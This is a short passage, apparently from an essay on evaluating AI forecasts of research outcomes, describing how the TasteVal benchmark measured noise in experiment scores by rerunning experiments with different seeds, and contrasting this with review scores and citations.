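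Experimental results contain noise too, but researchers can measure it by repeating the experiment. For *TasteVal* (2026), in which models predict the scores of machine learning experiments, researchers ran 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds. They estimated from the variation that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of 0.211 on the study's scale. A comparable estimate for review scores required a second committee, and citations can't be measured this way because the same paper can't be published twice.
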